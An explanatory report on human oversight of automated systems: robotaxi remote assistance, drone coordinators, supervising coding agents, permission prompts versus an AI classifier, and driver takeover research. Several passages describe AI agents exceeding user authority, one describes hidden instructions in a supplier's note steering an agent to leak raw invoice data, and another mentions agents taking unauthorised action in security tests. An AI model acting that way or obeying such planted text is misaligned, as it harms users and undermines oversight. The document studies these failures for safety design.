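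If a power cut adds 200 requests over ten minutes, a total of 283 arrive and the assistants answer 120, leaving about 163 waiting. The assistants can then answer only 3.7 more requests a minute than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes about another 45 minutes. If they answer in order, a car that asks for help at the end of the ten minutes waits nearly 14 minutes. Yet the staffing looks adequate over the whole hour, because 700 requests arrive and 12 assistants can answer 720.

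| Assistants | Share of time busy on a normal day | Average wait on a normal day | Requests waiting after the ten minutes | Further time to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93% | 68 seconds | 193 | Nearly 5 hours |
| 12 | 69% | 3 seconds | 163 | 45 minutes |
| 15 | 56% | Under 1 second | 133 | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 42% | Under 1 second | 83 | 7 minutes |

Avoiding any backlog would take 29 assistants, who would be busy less than a third of the time on a normal day. Employing that many is expensive, and people with so little to do may lose concentration. Reducing the number of requests can work better. If the cars handled half of the extra cases themselves, 12 assistants would have 63 requests waiting instead of 163 and would clear them in 17 minutes. The total time cars spend waiting would fall by about 80%, because each request removed also shortens the wait for those behind it.

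Sharing the work across the team also shortens waits. If each of the 12 assistants looked after a fixed set of 83 cars, the average wait on a normal day would rise from three seconds to more than two minutes, since one assistant might have a queue while another had nothing to do. But an assistant on a shared team has usually never seen the car before and needs time to understand its situation. Cummings and Mitchell describe this reorientation as part of interaction time but could not measure it separately.

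### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But in some cases a car would also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller power cuts.

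Waymo (2026) gives the fullest timeline in its response to California's transport regulator. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above usual and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

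Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, staff or others had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo cautions that not all of the stops involved dark signals and some may have been due to ordinary traffic.

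At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's representative cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed the figures three weeks later.

According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At least 63 cars needed manual retrieval, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

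City officials told a hearing in March that Waymo had also been slow to respond to emergency staff, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, whose questions were more urgent than the routine ones from cars. Waymo has since begun ranking problems by priority.

Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This is fair in that most cars could cross most dark signals. But the rule requiring them to request human approval for something they could usually do alone was itself a design choice. The rule caused few problems with a small fleet and a few broken signals, but in a large power cut, hundreds of cars had the same reason to request approval on the same evening.

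The cars also made the problem worse for each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who handles one car at a time may tell it to proceed while the car in front is still waiting for an answer. In such a jam, someone has to decide which car moves first. The calculation for 1,000 cars assumes that one car's delay doesn't create work for another.

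More assistants would not have solved every problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and a car without a connection can't reach even an idle assistant. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog but has not published the number of requests or their waiting times, so outsiders can't calculate how many assistants it would have needed.

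Waymo's fixes mostly reduce or anticipate requests. Staff can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context so that they ask for help less often. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The alert might have shortened the 55 minutes between the rise in requests and the suspension of service. Marking an area is useful only if the cars are right to proceed when they would previously have asked for help.

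### What remote assistants can do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The 70 include a US-based team that handles collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 are available for routine questions. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan.

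The ratio doesn't measure fan-out, because not all 3,000 vehicles are on the road at once and the assistants don't watch the cars continuously. If all 3,000 were driving and the assistants were busy 70% of the time, they could give each car one minute of help about once an hour. No one outside the company knows whether the cars need more or less than that. The ratio may also have changed since February, as the service has grown. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, the most Waymo has recorded there in a month.

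Waymo's remote assistants normally only advise, and the car can reject their advice. Some US-based staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a traffic lane, but in February Waymo told Congress that staff had never done this outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

Other companies give their assistants different powers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Tesla said its assistants can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. May Mobility's can suggest manoeuvres or approve ones that the vehicle proposes. The lorry company Aurora (2026) lets its assistants advise but not drive, and if nobody answers, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. This fallback matters most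 when requests are backed up, because it determines whether a long wait is dangerous or just inconvenient.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Without that number, the ratio of cars to assistants can't show whether a fleet has enough staff. A high ratio could mean that the cars rarely need help or that they wait a long time for it.

A remote assistant's advice can also do harm. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car could have rejected the advice but didn't. A company that judges its assistants only by how quickly they clear the queue may shorten waits but get worse answers. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported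 that Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the waiting-time formula, argued after the power cut that regulators need to govern how companies use remote assistance.

### One pilot, several delivery drones

Aviation regulators start by assuming that each aircraft has its own pilot. Under Part 107, the standard US rules for small drones, a person needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly more than one at a time. Large delivery companies instead operate under individual approvals and exemptions.

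In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general framework for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. It would make the company responsible for safe operation, with a supervisor in charge overall and flight coordinators overseeing largely automated flights. A company with the simpler kind of delivery permit could have up to 100 drones active at once. That limit applies to the company's whole fleet and doesn't show how many drones one coordinator could handle if a change in the weather meant they all needed new routes.

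A delivery drone also can't wait as long as a car for a decision, because it can't hover indefinitely. If nine drones need diverting at once, each with eight minutes of spare battery, and a coordinator takes one minute per diversion, the ninth will run out of time. An automatic return or landing can remove that limit, provided the landing place is safe and other drones aren't heading for it too.

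### Several AI agents at once

A developer who starts several coding agents has the same kind of job. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its result takes 10 minutes to review, fan-out is three. If the next version of the agent does the same work in 10 minutes but review takes as long as before, fan-out falls to two. The developer completes six jobs an hour in both cases, just as the operator of the slow robots covered no more ground than the operator of the fast ones. Once reviews fill the developer's time, faster agents or more of them only lengthen the queue for review.

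The developer can supervise more agents by spending less time on each review. At two minutes per review, one person could supervise 11 of the original agents. But fan-out includes only machines that keep working acceptably, and a developer who reviews too quickly can't tell which ones do. Neglect time is also harder to observe in an agent than in a robot that stops at a tree. An agent that misunderstands the job after five minutes will often keep working for the remaining 15 and report success. Its neglect time is five minutes, though the developer planned for 20.

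Switching between jobs adds time. If the developer needs five minutes to recall what an agent was supposed to do, each interaction takes 15 minutes instead of 10, and fan-out drops from three to about 2.3. Jobs in the same program may also affect each other. Two agents that edit the same file can each produce working code that fails when the developer combines it. A formula that assumes independent machines leaves out the time needed to fix this.

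There is less evidence from practice for coding agents than for drones, and most of it comes from developers' own accounts. Some of the developers whom Park and colleagues studied turned to other tasks while an agent worked, which shows that they had free time but not how many agents they could have supervised well. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (October 2025), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had been sceptical because he could review only so fast, and that he still focused on one significant change at a time. But he found he could run other jobs alongside it, such as research questions and small maintenance tasks. The calculation supports his choice, because these jobs need little review or their mistakes do little damage.

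Some tools let the developer instruct one lead agent, which divides the work among others. Like directing a swarm, this can raise the number of agents far beyond what the developer could instruct individually. But if the lead agent misreads the request, it can pass the same mistake to all of them. Even agents with separate instructions may depend on the same test server. If it fails, they may all stop and ask for help within a minute of each other, or each may find its own way around the failure.

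## Approving actions one at a time

Many AI agents stop and ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 had such approval gates. These gates put a human in the loop in the narrow sense, but they protect the user only if that human refuses the actions that should be refused.

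### From request to answer

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent generates a command that would delete a folder called "old-backups". The software around the language model asks the developer to approve the command before running it. If the developer approves, the software runs the command and passes the result to the model, which continues the job. If the developer refuses, the model receives the refusal as text and generates a different step.

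In a company, the person who started the agent may not be the right one to approve its actions. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a separate service that handles approvals for many agents. An agent sends it the proposed action, the state of the task and the rules that apply. The service decides whether the action needs a person's approval, works out who has the authority to give it, and contacts them by chat, email or another channel. Meanwhile, the agent checks back at intervals or waits for a notification.

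A refusal stops one action, but the agent still has the same goal. If it isn't allowed to delete a folder, it might move the folder to another disk or delete something else. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They recommend that tools let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

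### Designing the gate

The designer first chooses which actions need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common method, in which software blocks anything on a forbidden list, allows anything on a safe list and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before submitting a computing job or writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, where a change could alter the agents' own permissions.

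Designers must also decide what to show the person. Wang and colleagues found that most prompts show only the raw command, which may reveal little about its effect. For example, a command to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made the command's effect clear (some cases involved both).

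Sometimes a clear command doesn't give the user enough information to decide whether to approve it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user needs an independent record of where the contents came from to see the problem.

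Hossain and colleagues tested how much such information helps. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
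| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, because with 20 people per group the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People also took about twice as long to answer the fuller prompts as the short description. Answering 200 requests a day at 33 seconds each would take nearly two hours, so a designer can use such prompts only for a small share of actions.

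An approval can cover one action, the rest of the session or every future action of the same kind. Wang and colleagues found that an "always allow" option is the most common way products reduce the number of prompts, and each use permanently widens what the agent can do without asking. Even a one-time approval can fail if the action changes after the user approves it. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend tying the approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them changes.

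Finally, the designer has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. At most gates, the action doesn't go ahead. When Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs unattended, it denies any action that needs approval unless the user has set up another way to grant it, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. Denying the action is safe if the agent can stop where it is, but not if it is halfway through moving customer records. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a time limit for each decision and a second reviewer in case the first is unavailable.

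### People against an automated check

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. File reads and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

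To support the change, Anthropic compared the classifier with people and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

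The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
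| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human catch rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts closely after answering many of them. But fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. They may have already had the habit of clicking yes from their own work, or they may not have understood the commands. As in other monitoring tasks, they also had little reason to expect a rare signal.

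In Anthropic's data from ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one command in 5,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.98%. Measuring how many dangerous commands users miss requires either planting some or later investigating what users approved.

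Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### What the figures imply

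Together, people and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They stopped 6, which suggests that both found some of the same commands hard to recognise.

Suppose a developer's agent requests permission 200 times a day and one request in 5,000 is dangerous, so that a dangerous one comes up every 25 days on average. If the catch rates from the study apply, the developer can expect these intervals between misses:

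| Who reviews the requests | Dangerous requests missed | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 25 days |
| A person, at the rate after 50 prompts | 95% | 26 days |
| A person, at the average rate | 86.4% | 29 days |
| The classifier | 11.0% | 227 days |
| The classifier and a person | 10.4% | 239 days |

The human gate adds only about four days to the average interval, while the classifier makes it nine times as long. A person who keeps reviewing everything alongside the classifier stops one more dangerous command about every 4,400 days. At five seconds per prompt, each additional command stopped takes around 1,200 hours of reading.

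The results are also relevant to deciding when to give an agent more freedom. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate those approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. The study supports this warning, because people who approve about 86% of clearly dangerous commands will also build up a long record of approvals for a harmful type of command. Before automating a type of approval, an organisation would need to check what the approved actions did.

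### How much the study proves

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without interruption. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose customer database was at risk might read more carefully, although the 97% approval rate gives little reason to expect much more care with routine prompts. Because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, the study doesn't show how either reviewer handles a command that is harmful only in context.

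The comparison also left out wrongly blocked actions, which matter because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of the 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some dangerous actions in real work.

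Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

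Outside researchers have found much higher error rates for the classifier on different tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, whose wording left it unclear how far the agent could go. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because more than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues note that these deliberately ambiguous tasks differ from ordinary use, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

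*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same tasks. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). The checks in Qwen Code and Codex, two competing agents, missed 80% and 93% of unauthorised actions. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. For Claude Code, it reduced the misses to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on the doubtful cases, which the software treats as a block.

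The main problem was missing information. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. One request was to delete old experiment files, but it didn't mention that the user meant only their own. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests, the checks missed 8% to 26% of the same actions, compared with 67% to 92% before. They also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents themselves received the rules at the start, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

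Stating limits in advance therefore seems better than relying on anyone to catch mistakes later, but in this test the researchers took the limits from the answer key, and ordinary users may not think of them. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that users wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than either approving actions one at a time or automated review. People had explicitly approved most of the overreach themselves.

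Independent evidence also shows that human reviewers miss many unsafe requests, although the share they miss varies. When given a short description, volunteers in a study by Hossain and colleagues stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and their task was to judge them, so they had more reason to look for problems. Neither study measures how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects, where such commands are rare but have real consequences.

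### What people should still approve

Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on. Its documentation says auto mode is not "a replacement for review on sensitive operations". This advice is consistent with the study if users review these changes more carefully than they usually review prompts. The user may also know something the classifier can't see, such as who owns a set of files or that a colleague is using the server today.

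This kind of review may work well for plans. A plan arrives once, before the work begins, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. A request to approve a command in the middle of a job interrupts them and often takes technical knowledge to interpret. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch harmful ones. In Claude Code, a user rejects a plan by choosing to keep planning and saying what to change, so many rejections may concern taste or missing features instead of danger. An experiment could plant a harmful step in some plans and count how many users notice it.

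Approving a plan can also have larger consequences than approving a command. In Claude Code, one way to accept a plan switches the agent to auto mode, while another keeps the user reviewing each edit. A hurried choice can decide whether the user sees the next hundred actions. The user could also make the kind of mode error that pilots make, because the keys that normally switch modes approve the plan while the approval prompt is open.

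A careful human reviewer can also stop a serious action. The UK AI Security Institute's own *Incident Report* describes security tests in July 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The maintainer of an outside software project refused to approve the most serious attempt. The maintainer was reviewing a proposed change to the project's code, rather than answering a stream of prompts from their own agent.

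Designers can create similar conditions by asking for approval less often. One method is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The sandbox's limits have to be set correctly, because automatic approval removes prompts that might have revealed a mistake in them.

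Fewer prompts can make each minute of review more useful. If one command in 5,000 is dangerous and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they read about 37,000 prompts for each one they stop, which takes 51 hours at five seconds per prompt. Suppose a team instead asks for approval only of changes to production systems, where one in 100 is dangerous, and gives the reviewer independent information about each change's effect. Even if the reviewer catches only 40% of the dangerous changes and needs 33 seconds per decision, they stop one for every 250 changes they read, which takes about 2.3 hours.

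## Taking over when the machine fails, and staying able to

When the machine fails, the operator has to do its job, often at a few seconds' notice and after months of not doing it, whereas at an approval gate the operator only has to answer yes or no.

### From the first sign to control

A takeover has five steps. The operator notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, decides what to do, acts, and then stabilises the system.

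| Step | Driver with a stopped lorry ahead | Developer whose agent is deleting the wrong records |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears a warning and looks up | Sees an unexpected deletion in the log |
| Understand | Sees that the lorry is stationary and the next lane is full | Finds out which records are gone and whether the agent is still running |
| Decide | Chooses to brake, not swerve | Chooses to stop the agent at once |
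| Act | Moves a foot to the brake and presses | Presses the stop key |
| Stabilise | Keeps the car in its lane until it has stopped | Restores the records and checks that the program still works |

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 108 kilometres per hour (30 metres per second) when it warns its driver of a lorry stopped 150 metres ahead. At that speed the collision is five seconds away, but the driver has less time than that to respond, because the car also needs room to stop. If D is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the deceleration, the time budget is:

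B = D/v − v/(2a)

If the driver brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, 5 − 2.1 = 2.9 seconds remain for the first four steps. A driver who brakes after 2.72 seconds stops 4 metres short of the lorry, while one who brakes a second later hits it at about 69 kilometres per hour.

The figure of 2.72 seconds is an average from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Average times in different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this range depends on how long drivers had to take over; those in the slowest condition had a 60-second countdown. A slow takeover can be a careful one, because drivers with time to spare often check their mirrors or adjust their seat first.

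Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Getting a warning, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
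| A warning by sound or vibration, not by sight alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each rest on five or fewer studies. A separate review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, reports a much larger effect for warnings, which reduced takeover time by 64.7%. The effect of traffic is unsettled. In that review, heavier traffic was associated with shorter takeover times, but Zhang and colleagues found that traffic lengthened them by about half a second.

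Average takeover times understate the danger, because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. Conditions with longer averages also had more variation between drivers. Some drivers never responded, and the studies left them out of the average. Earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds, or that 10 seconds is adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe figure, because average times can't show how often drivers fail completely.

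A driver can have a hand on the wheel without being in control of the car. Takeover time normally ends with the driver's first input, and the 2.72 seconds doesn't include the last step, stabilising the car. In a number of the studies, the first input meant turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way, which a driver can do without having seen the car in the next lane. Several experiments found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering severely.

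*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) built statistical models from 753 simulated takeovers and tested them on 729 others. The models accurately predicted how long drivers took to take over and how likely they were to crash, but predicted how they braked only moderately well.

### Bainbridge's argument

The people in these experiments could at least drive. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper mostly about industrial plants, argued that automation also takes away the ability to do the job. The argument has five premises:

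1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the others, plus the job of checking that the automatic part works.
2. Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. After long enough watching a computer, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one.
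3. Knowledge of how the process behaves develops only through use and feedback, and people recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom lessons without practice don't stick.
4. Good decisions need an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
5. When someone has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already. The operator needs unusual actions, and so more skill than in normal running.

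Operators face the hardest cases with the least preparation, and better automation makes this worse by giving them fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The effect could also take a generation to appear, because the operators of 1983 had learned by running plants by hand and their successors would not have that experience.

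Automation can also delay the first step of a takeover by hiding a fault while it grows. Suppose a tank starts to leak and the controller opens the inlet valve wider to keep the level steady. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it falls quickly. An operator filling the tank by hand would have noticed much earlier that the valve had to be opened wider.

Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. To the company this was a breach of discipline, but by Bainbridge's argument the practice at manual control also kept the operators able to take over.

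The argument applies only where a person has to take over, and Bainbridge specified when that should be. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual response is acceptable. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

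### The out-of-the-loop experiments

The paper reports no experiment, but researchers can test the second, third and fourth premises. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the fourth in 1995. They studied navigation decisions for a car journey, using an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from specialists). They compared five arrangements: the person decided alone, the system advised the person, the system acted with the person's consent, the system acted unless the person vetoed it, or the system decided alone. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

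People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had been deciding for themselves all along. When Endsley and Kiris asked questions to measure situation awareness, people under full automation knew the basic facts about as well as the others did, but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the task. Keeping people partly involved reduced the loss. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, in which people saw the information but did not have to use it.

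This suggests that displays showing operators more data would not have helped much. It also fits Bainbridge's description, in which operators keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made, rather than raw readings.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later experiment with 30 people, used a simulated control task in which the computer took over different parts of the work. Having the computer carry out decisions helped most while the automation worked, but hurt recovery when it failed. Having the computer choose between options lowered workload and raised situation awareness. In this task, carrying out actions seems to have done more than choosing them to keep people ready to take over, so keeping a person involved doesn't always mean leaving the choice to them.

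The participants in both experiments had only just learned a laboratory task. The results show that awareness can fade within a session, but they can't show what happens to an expert's skill over years. The doubts about whether such results carry over to licensed crews also apply.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 kilometres per hour with a safety driver behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

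| Seconds before impact | What the car detected | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | An object, which it classified as a vehicle | Continued, because the object was not in its path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The same object, alternately "vehicle" and "other" | Predicted that it would stay still or drive along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Predicted, a moment later, that it would travel along the next lane |
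| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The car never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as an object that had just appeared even though she was walking steadily across the road.

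Uber had programmed the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. During that second the car was supposed to check the hazard while the safety driver took over, but it gave the driver no alert. After that, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce its force. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, while drivers in the simulator studies took 2.72 seconds on average to respond. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for most people.

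Uber built its test car from a Volvo that had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber set this to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre also found that a standard car of the same model either stopped in time or slowed down a great deal.

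The safety driver was the remaining safeguard. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and she braked after the impact.

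NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That margin was not large, since takeovers without any warning averaged 2.40 seconds in the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected. Drivers who followed Uber's rule to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake should have been faster.

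Uber had also weakened its human supervision. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one watching the road and the other noting what the system did. After installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, Uber gave both jobs to one person. The change removed someone who might have seen the hazard or objected to the driver using a phone. A camera faced the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's before the crash.

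She lacked the current picture of the situation that Bainbridge's fourth premise describes, and a record of uneventful trips had given her little reason to maintain it. The crash isn't an example of faded skill, because she had completed three weeks of training and driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB treats her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and faults Uber for having no effective measures against it. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had put a second person back in the car, kept the Volvo's braking system switched on and installed a camera that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds.

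### How much skill people lose

Bainbridge's second and third premises concern what happens over months and years, which is harder to study than a session in a simulator. The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious areas on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after.

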